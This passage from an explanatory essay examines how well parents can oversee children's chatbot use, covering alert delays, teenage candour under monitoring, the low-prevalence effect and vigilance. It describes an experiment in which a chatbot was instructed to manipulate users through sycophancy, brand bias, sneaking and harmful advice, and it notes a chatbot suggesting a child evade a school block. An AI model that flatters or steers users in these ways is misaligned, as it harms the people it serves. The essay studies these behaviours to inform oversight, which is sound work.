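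OpenAI doesn't publish how long review or delivery takes, and outside testers have measured only some of the delay. The table uses invented times to show where delays might occur.

| Step | Evening, parent at home | Afternoon, parent at work | 1 a.m., parent asleep until 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Review | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Delivery | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
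| Notice | 5 min | 60 min | 5 h 28 min |
| Response | 2 min | 40 min | 2 min |
| Total | 39 min | 2 h 12 min | 6 h 2 min |

If the company cut its review from 30 minutes to 5, the evening delay would fall from 39 minutes to 14. The night delay wouldn't change, because the parent would still wake at seven, so whether the alert wakes the parent matters far more at night than how fast the company works. During the working day, much of the delay depends on whether the parent can check their phone and whether somebody closer can go to the child. A call to the school may save most of the 40 minutes.

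Use at night and during school hours is common enough to matter. Of the 2,072 young people in the device study who used chatbot apps, 39% had used them at least once between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., and 67% had used them at least once during school hours. These figures don't show how much of the chatting happens at those times.

Detection may take much longer than a minute when the harm builds up gradually. An automatic system can flag an explicit statement about suicide at once, but it may need days of messages to detect growing dependence or a worsening eating problem. The parent's response can also involve a delay that the table leaves out. A ChatGPT alert contains no transcript, so the parent knows roughly what kind of concern there is and has to find out the rest from the child.

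Even the quickest of these cases would usually be too slow to count as real time in the strict sense, because a child who sends six messages, one a minute, will finish the conversation long before a half-hour review ends. OpenAI warns that its safety notifications "are not real-time monitoring" and that alerts may not be available until a few hours after the accounts are linked. A parent who sets them up at bedtime because of a worry may therefore get no alerts that night.

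An alert that takes 39 minutes may arrive in time for a slow-moving problem, but it could easily be too late for a child in immediate danger.

Parents can avoid the night-time delay, the worst case in the table, by making the chatbot unavailable while they sleep. ChatGPT's parental controls let them schedule "quiet hours", which are off by default. But a distressed child who opens ChatGPT at 1 a.m. during quiet hours won't get a suggestion to contact a helpline. The better choice depends on whether the child has anyone else to turn to at that hour.

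### Whether being watched makes teenagers less candid

The most serious objection to reading a teenager's chats is that the teenager may stop writing anything revealing. The parent would lose the information, and the effect could be worse for the child, who may have had nowhere else to say it. A chatbot that reports to a parent is no longer outside the teenager's social world, and Berkane and colleagues cite earlier research in which teenagers expected conversational agents to be good listeners and keep secrets precisely because the agents were outside it.

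One expert interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged every conversation for parents, and another warned that automatic alerts could damage trust. Outside a crisis, the experts mostly preferred to point the child towards practical resources and professionals, but one participant, speaking as a parent, "100%" wanted to be contacted about suicidal messages. The experts were giving informed opinions about what teenagers would do and had no measurements of it.

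The keystroke study gives some evidence that monitoring doesn't stop children from raising sensitive subjects with chatbots. Every child in it had a parental monitoring app on their device, yet 16% engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot at least once, 21% typed something violent and 12% sought support for feelings such as sadness or anxiety.

But the study can't show how much the children held back, because it had no unmonitored comparison group and didn't establish what the children thought their parents could see. The 12% is well below the 37% of young AI users who told Common Sense Media that they had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Reticence could explain some of that gap, but some surely comes from the measures. The survey covered any discussion of feelings at any time, while the keystroke study covered requests for support typed into apps over nine months. Maheux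 and colleagues think that children under less supervision may write more risky content than their sample did, and that older teenagers may be better at avoiding monitoring. A trial that randomly assigned families to different kinds of monitoring would be much more informative.

Even a moderate loss of candour could cancel the benefit of reading everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a parent who reads every chat recognises 80% of the harmful ones, but the teenager responds by taking 40% of harmful conversations elsewhere. The parent then catches 48% of the total. An alert system that recognises only 60% of harmful conversations, but leads the teenager to take just 10% elsewhere, would catch 54%. With these numbers, reading everything catches more only if the teenager moves fewer than about a third of the harmful conversations. That seems safe to assume for a seven-year-old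 who chats at the kitchen table, but much less so for a sixteen-year-old. If the assumption is wrong, the chats the parent can still read will show reassuringly few problems.

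## Whether untrained people recognise harm when they read it

Even with the whole conversation open and enough time to read it, how well untrained adults recognise harm depends heavily on the kind of harm. They are fairly good at noticing that someone is writing about suicide, but seem to be poor at noticing that a chatbot is flattering or steering the person it talks to.

### A chatbot that manipulates its users

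The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment from the MIT Media Lab. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 American adults to use a chatbot for two tasks, planning a week in Paris and researching the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. A language model wrote the chatbot's replies live, with instructions to manipulate the user at five set points in each task. Each participant received 28 replies, ten of them manipulative by design.

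Both tasks contained one example of each of five "dark patterns", the researchers' term for tricks that steer people in ways that may go against their interests:

- Sycophancy: empty praise for the user's taste or instincts, followed by a suggestion.
- Brand bias: a warm description of one option and a single flat sentence about the other. In the Paris task, the chatbot favoured a hotel with a higher price and lower ratings.
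- Anthropomorphism: a claim to human experience, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- Sneaking: a topic the user never raised, introduced as if it followed naturally.
- Harmful advice, mostly mild, such as putting internal messages and clients' names into the presentation.

Participants could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. After each manipulative reply they also made a choice, such as picking a hotel, which showed whether they went along with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five conditions. Two groups read a briefing on the five dark patterns, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing, but a separate AI system monitored their conversations. When it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected pattern and prompted the user to reconsider.

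| Condition | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered choices followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, written answer required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

80% of participants flagged none of their ten manipulative replies, and the median flagging rate was 0% in every condition. The differences between conditions weren't statistically significant. People flagged anthropomorphism most often, 14% of the time. They flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time. They flagged harmful advice 2% of the time, though it always came in the last reply of a task, when they may have been tired or in a hurry to finish.

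The dismissible warnings cut the share of steered choices that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, the only significant improvement over no help. Half of the people without help picked the pricier, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. But people who got the warnings flagged hardly more messages than those without help, and they didn't report more manipulation afterwards. Such warnings are useful to the person in the chat, who only has to make a better decision, but less useful for preparing an overseer, who has to recognise the manipulation.

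People probably noticed more than they flagged. Flagging was optional and interrupted the task, and three of the five groups had not been told what to look for. Someone who has just typed an answer to a warning also has little reason to flag the same message, which may explain the 0.7%. But after the tasks, everyone rated how present dark patterns had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present), which took almost no effort. The group averages ran from 3.1 to 3.6, below the middle of the scale, even though more than a third of the replies were manipulative by design. So most people don't seem to have noticed much manipulation that they left unflagged.

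### The same replies, read with a codebook

Two of the researchers read a random sample of 150 replies from these conversations, 51 scripted as manipulative and 99 as neutral. They worked separately, using a codebook that defined the five tricks, and saw each reply with only the user's preceding message. Neither knew which replies were scripted as manipulative. Each researcher found manipulation in 45 of the 51 manipulative replies (88%) and flagged 2 of the 99 neutral ones (2%), for a d′ of about 3.2, which is better than the invented teacher's 2.5. Both caught all 12 examples of harmful advice in the sample, a category that participants flagged 2% of the time.

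The two readers mostly missed different replies. Together they caught 50 of the 51, including 40 that both caught. Two careful readers working independently can catch noticeably more than one, though they also raise a few more false alarms.

The coders' results show that a prepared reader could find the evidence in the text, but not how well a prepared parent would do. The coders were the study's lead authors, so they knew what kinds of manipulation the chatbot was supposed to produce. They also had to judge every reply, while participants had to decide for themselves when to flag one. The participants were also using the chatbot to plan a trip, not checking it as third parties with no other task.

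A parent reading a child's chat falls somewhere between the participants and the coders, with no trip to plan but no codebook either. A follow-up study could give untrained adults the same 150 replies and no other task, with a codebook for half of them. It would show how much of the gap comes from the codebook and how much from having no other task. The participants' flagging rate also covers only the scripted replies, so it is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate and can't give a d′ to compare with the coders' 3.2.

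### What parents worry about when they read

The 24 parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed were closer to real overseers, since they read the exchanges with a child in mind. But the study has no right answers to score them against. The researchers narrowed a pool of simulated exchanges to 66, asked four other parents to rate each for realism and concern, and kept realistic ones on which the concern ratings varied. The final 12 included exchanges with a child who wants to start a small fire in their room without getting caught, one who wants perfect scores and no mistakes in class, and one who tells the chatbot "I love you".

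Concern about what the child might intend was by far the most common reaction. Ten parents objected to how the reply was delivered, mostly because it didn't take the risk seriously enough. Eight thought a child would struggle to understand the reply, and seven worried about its emotional effect. Five noticed that the chatbot had introduced an idea the child hadn't asked about. For example, when a child asked how to get round a school's block on a social platform, some parents disliked the chatbot's suggestion to try it at home.

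Parents also found opposite faults in the same exchange. When the chatbot refused to tell a child how to open a door without a key, one parent thought it seemed "broken", because there could be an innocent reason for asking. Another wanted it to teach more firmly that a locked door is locked for a reason. Both parents understood the exchange but filled in the missing context differently. A parent whose own child had written the message could have asked what the child was trying to open.

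These interviews probably make parents look more alert than they would be at home. An interviewer showed them each exchange and asked whether it concerned them, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that the same issues may stand out less in everyday use.

### Judging suicide risk from text

Suicide risk is the one area where researchers have compared lay and expert readers on a decent scale. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) used posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people who are struggling with suicidal thoughts or worried about someone else. Four specialists in suicide assessment and a larger group of paid online workers sorted the writers into four levels of risk. The workers had detailed instructions, and the researchers accepted only those who got seven clear examples right.

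The specialists agreed with one another well, averaging 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, while the online workers reached 0.55. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), a later study with four psychiatrists, reports agreement of 0.79 between pairs and 0.69 across the group, so the specialists' figure doesn't look like a fluke.

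The next table compares the workers' combined verdict with the specialists' for 245 people.

| Specialists' verdict | Workers: none | Workers: low | Workers: moderate | Workers: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36 people) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The workers gave the same rating as the specialists for only half of the people. But they rarely missed the worst cases. Of the 44 people the specialists rated as severe risk, the workers rated 42 as moderate or severe. Most of their mistakes were overestimates. They rated 96 people as severe, and the specialists gave 34 of those people the same rating.

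Counting a verdict of moderate or severe as a flag, the workers had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 37%. That gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a negative criterion, meaning they leaned towards flagging. When the danger is suicide, it is mostly better to raise false alarms than to miss cases.

A parent could do better or worse than these workers. The false-alarm rate should be much lower on ordinary chats, because even the low-risk people in this study had posted in a forum about suicide, while most of a child's harmless chats are about things like fractions. But each of the workers' verdicts combined at least three people's judgments, and a parent reads alone. The workers also knew from the forum's name what the posts were about, so they only had to grade the risk, whereas a parent has to notice it in the middle of a chat about something else.

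Without that pointer, lay readers may underestimate distress instead. Shing and colleagues mention a 2014 study of tweets in which two novices tended to see no distress where an expert saw low distress. This evidence is thin, but it is relevant because a child's chats are probably more like ordinary tweets than posts on a suicide forum.

Short messages are difficult for specialists too. In *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017), online workers sorted tweets that mentioned suicide, and two experts then reviewed the ones the workers had disagreed on. Where the two experts agreed, the workers' combined label matched theirs about 84% of the time. But the experts often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.52. For instance, they put "To me, suicide seems selfish" in different categories. Unlike these readers, a parent can ask the writer what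 they meant.

### Slang

Children also use words that adults don't know, or know with a different meaning. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested how well people understood 100 expressions from games, social media and videos.

| Group | Basic meaning | Change of meaning with context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 children aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
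| 18 parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| 12 professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

Parents understood about two thirds of the expressions but recognised only about a third of the possible harms. "Let him cook" can be sincere encouragement or mockery, depending on the context. "Kys" looks like any other abbreviation but means "kill yourself". Parents did worst with meanings that differ between platforms (29%) and with expressions less than three months old (31%).

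The gap between children and adults is probably exaggerated. The researchers picked the expressions because children use them, and children helped to establish the correct meanings. The children also explained expressions in their own words with the help of screenshots, while the adults filled in an online questionnaire. Children use these expressions with one another and may write more plainly when they want help from a chatbot, though role-play with an invented character could well bring the slang back. An adult can look up a strange word, so the more dangerous expressions are those made of familiar words, which an adult has no reason to look up.

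### Judging whether a reply is safe

A parent who notices a child's distress may also need to judge whether the chatbot responded well. The Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, an established test of this skill, asks people to rate how appropriate 48 replies to suicidal statements are. The score is the total difference between their ratings and those of expert suicidologists, so a lower score is better. McBain and colleagues (2025) gave the test to three AI models, now old, in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*. A review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, compares the models' scores with those of human groups. One model scored 54.5, about the same as untrained school staff, and another scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with master's degrees.

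Averaged over the 48 replies, untrained school staff differed from the experts by about 1.1 points per reply, and the counsellors by a little under 1 point. The difference is surprisingly small on a seven-point scale. But an average can hide a few serious mistakes, and approving one dangerous reply matters more than rating ten decent ones slightly too high. There seems to be no published test in which parents and clinicians rate the same chatbot replies to children.

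Such a test would first need an answer that experts agree on. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed widely, even after practising with the rating scales together for 90 minutes. One gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. Of the replies that the more lenient psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5 for boundaries, the stricter one rated 96% a 2. Both could explain their standard, and more practice would probably not have changed it.

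Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated chats with suicidal users in a few broad categories, including "best practice", "suboptimal" and "high potential for harm", and they generally agreed. A parent would probably also find it easier to judge whether a reply could get a child hurt than whether it showed enough empathy.

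### What brief training adds

The briefing in the *AI Watchdog* experiment is the closest equivalent to a leaflet for parents. The two groups that read it flagged 10% to 11% of the manipulative replies, compared with 3.7% for people without help. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real but modest benefit. Even if the briefing did nearly triple the flagging rate, people who read it still did not flag about nine in ten manipulative replies. Having people write an example of a manipulative message, as well as read the definitions, made almost no difference.

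Research on misinformation is more encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people on "inoculation" (showing people weakened examples of manipulation in advance). Inoculation made people better at telling good content from bad without making them distrust everything, so it seems to raise d′ and not merely lower the criterion. But most of this research used static material such as social media posts, whereas a chatbot mixes manipulative replies with helpful ones. Another five studies, with 7,286 people, found that inoculation helped people identify emotional manipulation but didn't make them better at judging what was true unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

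Written guidance may help more when it lists specific signs. The detailed instructions that Shing and colleagues wrote cover four groups of risk factors:

- thoughts, such as feeling like a burden to others
- feelings, such as hopelessness or agitation
- logistics, such as talk of methods or access to a gun
- context, such as an earlier attempt, a major change in life or isolation from friends and family

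Two of the specialists used these instructions, and their agreement score was 0.84. The other two had only their training and the definitions of the four risk levels, and scored 0.77. This compares just two pairs of people, so it is weak evidence that the instructions helped. The online workers also had the detailed instructions but scored only 0.55, so the instructions weren't enough to bring untrained readers to the specialists' level of agreement. Nobody tested workers without the instructions, so it is unknown how much they help untrained readers.

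Such a list might help parents more than it helped the workers, who had only the posts. A parent usually knows whether there is a gun in the house or whether a friendship has just ended, but may not have thought of this as relevant to what the child typed.

General experience of reading messages may not be enough to recognise harm. Mehta and Giunchiglia tested professional moderators who had worked on platforms for young people. The moderators recognised 38% of the risks expressed in slang, and parents recognised 35%. With only 12 moderators and 18 parents, that difference could be due to chance. A slang glossary given to parents in September would also lack many of the expressions in use by Christmas.

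### Which harms a lay reader can see

Explicit disclosures are the easiest to recognise. If a child writes that they want to die or have been cutting themselves, almost any adult reading it will know that it matters, and is more likely to misjudge its urgency than to dismiss it. A passing disclosure, like that of the boy who has been throwing his lunch away, is harder to spot because nothing in the surrounding conversation prompts the reader to stop there.

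Requests for something dangerous are also fairly easy to spot. The parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study readily questioned why a child would want to start a fire or hack an account. They couldn't tell from the text which children were merely curious, but an overseer doesn't need to know that to ask why.

Flattery is much harder to see, although the two coders, who knew the definition, mostly found it in single messages. It looks especially innocent when the user is a child, because adults praise children all the time and expect a patient tutor to do the same. To tell encouragement from sycophancy, a parent often has to read many messages and notice that the chatbot never disagrees.

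Gradual escalation may be the hardest kind of harm to recognise, and there is little evidence about how lay readers cope with it. The best-studied example is the grooming of children by adults. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) analysed chats between sexual predators and adults posing as children. The largest part of these conversations was about forming a relationship rather than sex, so a keyword search or a parent skimming for sexual words may miss much of the grooming. No study seems to compare lay and expert readers on such chats, let alone on chats in which a chatbot character behaves similarly.

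The experiments on AI chats mostly don't test whether people notice escalation. The *AI Watchdog* coders judged each reply with only one message of context. Driscoll and colleagues tried longer conversations in their pilot, but the four parents raised much the same concerns as they had about single exchanges. Because longer conversations were slow to check, the researchers dropped them so that each parent could review more examples. That was sensible for an interview study, but it means nobody knows whether parents would notice a chatbot character becoming slightly more possessive every evening. A parent who reads each evening's chat as it happens may get used to the change along with the child. Comparing tonight's conversation with one from a month ago would probably make the change easier to see.

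## Why rare harms are missed more often

Most of the reading tests in the last section included many harmful examples, but harmful content may make up well below 1% of an ordinary child's chats. When targets are that rare, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Suppose a father reads his son's chats every evening, and the first sixty are all about homework and football. He has learned, correctly, that the chats are almost always fine, and this can change how he reads the next one. He may stop sooner, skimming the first few exchanges about a history essay and closing the chat before he reaches the line about throwing lunches away. Or he may read that line but want more evidence before he treats it as a warning, so a remark he would have asked about in the first week now looks like a joke. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso,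 Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which people have separate thresholds for quitting the search and for identifying a target.

### Searches for rare objects

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found much the same when people looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%.

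Wolfe and colleagues also mixed common, rarer and very rare targets in one series. People missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. So finding some targets regularly didn't keep people from missing the rare ones. A parent who often comes across rude jokes in a child's chats may be no more likely to notice a mention of suicide.

The effect can be even larger when targets are about as rare as harmful chats. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

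Even trained experts doing serious work miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a report on a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, experts missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Rarity may likewise matter less for explicit statements such as "I want to die" than for passing hints, because explicit statements are easier to spot.

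### Road hazards and phishing emails

A live chat scrolls away, so it is more like the view from a moving car than a baggage image or a mammogram, which stays on the screen, like a transcript, until the reader moves on. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed 16 people dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether they had seen a hazard. Participants missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did, while their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. They could tell hazardous clips from safe ones almost as well when hazards were rare, but they were less willing to report a hazard. In a later experiment with hazards in 1% of clips, participants missed 56.9% of them.

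Emails are closer to chats, because the reader has to judge what somebody has written. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) adds that the 30 participants were undergraduates given brief training with examples of real and fraudulent emails. They could download an attachment, reply with one, or report the email as suspicious. They knew the study was about phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving something away), but not how many attacks to expect.

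Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so a drop from 20% to 5% reduced accuracy about as much as a drop from 5% to just over 1%. The experiment was small, and with three attacks per person at the lowest rate, one lapse makes a large difference. It still shows that the effect isn't limited to pictures. Unlike most parents, these participants had also just been trained and knew what to look for.

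Later phishing research mostly agrees but is less clear-cut. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, conclude that a high email load and a low share of phishing can influence how people classify emails. But their participants did little better than chance throughout, though they felt confident in their answers. If people can barely recognise phishing when it is common, making it rarer can't worsen their performance much. The same could be true of parents trying to recognise chatbot flattery.

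Workplace records don't show what people noticed, so they can't settle whether rare harms are missed more often. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated phishing emails sent to more than 50,000 Walmart employees. About 17% reported the email and 7% clicked on it. At least three quarters did neither, but some of them may have recognised the trick and deleted the email.

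No published experiment seems to have varied how often parents or professional content moderators encounter harmful chats. One obstacle is the amount of reading. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a phishing study in which half of the emails were fraudulent, notes that realistic rates would require participants to judge far more messages. If 0.2% of chats were harmful, a participant would have to read 10,000 chats to see 20 harmful ones.

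### What causes the extra misses

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many of the misses were keypress errors. Their participants made 1,400 searches, averaging under three seconds each, and nearly always had to press the key for "no target". The ten participants who could correct their previous answer missed 4% of common tools and 10% of rare ones, compared with 10% and 31% for the ten who couldn't. Participants had apparently seen many of the tools but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't raise the error rate when people can correct themselves, although with ten people a real rise from 4% to 10% could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

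When Kosovicheva and colleagues let people change their answers, people still missed 34.1% of rare road hazards and 18.0% of common ones, so slips in responding don't explain why they missed rare hazards more often. Slips are probably a small part of the problem for a parent too, because reading a chat takes much longer than three seconds. They may matter more for a teacher who clears a long list of chats with one click each.

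The best-supported explanation is that people adopt a higher criterion when targets are rare, meaning they need more evidence before they report one. Caruso and colleagues found this reliably across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The average shift in criterion was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, while discriminability, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, barely changed. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, so they provide little direct evidence about rates as low as those in chats. But the shift was larger when the gap between the common and rare rates was wider, so it may be larger still in chats.

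Some of this shift is sensible. At a base rate of 0.2%, a reader with the invented teacher's d′ of 2.5 would make the fewest mistakes by flagging only about 11% of harmful chats. But counting mistakes this way gives a missed suicide plan the same weight as an unnecessary question.

People also tend to stop searching early when targets are rare. They usually take less time to decide that nothing is there, and Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been speeding up just before they missed a target. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people missed 32% of rare letters. Eye tracking showed that in more than half of those misses, they had never looked at the letter. Early quitting may matter less in some tasks, as *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it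 as the explanation for missed rare targets in moving displays. It seems a serious risk with long transcripts, because a parent who stops reading halfway can't recognise anything harmful in the second half.

The newest explanation is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 adults make 1,420 searches each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, especially if targets were rare. In most analyses, target frequency added little to the researchers' predictions once they accounted for mind wandering.

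Dewis and colleagues don't conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, because their evidence only narrowly favoured that model and such a conclusion would be hard to reconcile with twenty years of earlier work. The experiment also relied on people's own reports, and researchers can't randomly assign people to daydream. People whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to decide that no target was there. So even if a log shows that a parent had a chat open for two minutes, the parent may not have read it properly.

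### What parents learn from their mistakes

Feedback can change the result considerably. In the road experiments, the extra misses largely depended on what people learned after each clip:

| Feedback after each clip | Missed when 50% had a hazard | Missed when 4% had a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Only when they missed a hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |

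When hazards are rare, people who get feedback after every search are mostly told that they were right to say "no hazard", and this seems to strengthen the habit of saying it. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports this. The criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every search than in studies that gave none.

Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite mistake and raise false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays held a target. The 106 people who got feedback missed targets more often when targets were rarer. The other 98, who got none, showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Psychologists use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for this tendency to widen a category as examples of it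 become rarer. In an earlier experiment by Levari and colleagues, people who saw fewer and fewer blue patches began to call ambiguous purplish ones blue. Similarly, a parent who has read only harmless chats for months might start to see ordinary sulking as a symptom.

These results are mixed. Neither Fleck and Mitroff nor Dewis and colleagues gave feedback, yet both experiments found more misses for rare targets. Cox's "rare" condition also had a target in one of every five displays, far more often than harm would appear in a child's chats. The absence of feedback seems to weaken the low-prevalence effect but doesn't reliably prevent it.

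Parents get some feedback, but they tend to learn about false alarms sooner than misses. A mother who asks about a worrying message usually finds out the same evening if it was a joke. If she passes over a real warning, she may not find out for months, if ever. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers similarly notice when they braked for nothing, and that this may make them less ready to respond to a real hazard. Nobody seems to have tested feedback that reveals only false alarms. It would probably make a parent flag too much at first and then, after several needless conversations, too little.

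A parent can make both mistakes in the same reading, because finding one sentence in a long transcript and interpreting an ambiguous one are different tasks. Boredom may lead the parent to stop searching early, and anxiety may have broadened what they count as harmful. They could then skim past a disclosure on page four and overreact to a sarcastic remark on page one.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

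Telling people about the effect doesn't seem to reduce it. In one experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of the participants that people often miss rare events and stressed the importance of finding them, but the warning made no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a similar warning in a school newsletter is unlikely to work much better.

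Becker and colleagues report that the effect also persists when people are forced to wait before answering or are shown which parts of a display they haven't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

Of the remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only a short burst of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also increased false alarms. Before reading their child's chats, a parent could judge ten example chats, half of them harmful, and see the answers. At two minutes each, that would take 20 minutes, almost as long as the 26 minutes needed to read a week of a typical daily user's chats. It is also unclear how long the benefit would last, because in the laboratory the real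 searches came immediately after the practice.

Researchers can also scatter the test items among the real ones. Becker and colleagues added 50 displays with a known target to a series of 250 real ones and told people immediately afterwards whether a target had been there. Among 102 students, this improved detection about as much as a single burst did, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, test items raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%, but people still missed about a quarter of the targets.

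The test items have to resemble the real targets. When people were looking for both Ts and Os but all the test items contained Ts, they got no better at finding Os. By analogy, practice with suicidal messages might not help a parent notice grooming. Varied examples might teach a broader category such as "danger", but Becker and colleagues say this still needs testing.

Airports already use a version of this method. Their software inserts pictures of fake weapons into images of real luggage, then immediately reveals to the screener that the weapon wasn't real. A school could ask its software supplier to put invented chats on a teacher's dashboard under made-up pupils' names. The school could then estimate the teacher's hit rate, which it otherwise can't do. Somebody would have to write convincing examples of every important harm and keep the slang up to date.

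At home, adding invented test messages to a child's own transcript would be a bad idea. The parent might believe for a minute that the child was suicidal, and the child would have good reason to object. The tests could also far outnumber the real harmful chats. At Becker and colleagues' ratio of one test to five real items, a parent who reads 200 real chats a year would also see 40 tests. If two of the real chats were harmful, 40 of the 42 alarming chats would be tests, and the parent might reasonably assume that the next one was too. Using a separate practice set avoids this.

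Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen the images, so the choice may depend mostly on cost. If two parents each independently miss 40% of harmful chats, together they miss only 16%. But their misses probably aren't independent, because both parents expect to find nothing and may skip the ends of long chats. Each may also read less carefully because the other is reading too.

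A second reader needs to work separately, without knowing what the first one flagged. This would double the time a school spends reading transcripts. Many families have no second adult available, and a teenager who dislikes one parent reading their chats will probably object more to two.

Changing the question may be more practical. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether one was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back when other researchers added a second step that asked whether the chosen item really was a target. The first step alone would be useless at an airport, because screeners would pick out something in every bag. A parent could use it by choosing the most worrying chat of the week and asking the child about it without first deciding whether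 it is harmful. Nobody seems to have tried this with chats. The parent would still have to read every chat and would ask about fifty questions a year, most of them unnecessary.

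## How attention declines over a long watch

Rare harms are hard to catch even in the first chat a parent opens, and a long watch makes them harder. People detect fewer signals the longer they look for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

During the Second World War, researchers began to study how attention declines over a long watch. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter on tank crews, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more signals as a flight went on, even though they were extensively trained and obviously motivated.

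### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study this. In his clock test, a pointer moved one step a second around a plain white face, and people had to report its rare jumps of two steps. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. That makes between 1 in 150 and 1 in 100 movements a double jump, which is still three to five times the invented base rate of 0.2% for harmful chats.

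When people watched for two hours without a break, their detection rate fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly until the end. Others rested for half an hour after watching for half an hour, and their performance recovered fully when they watched again.

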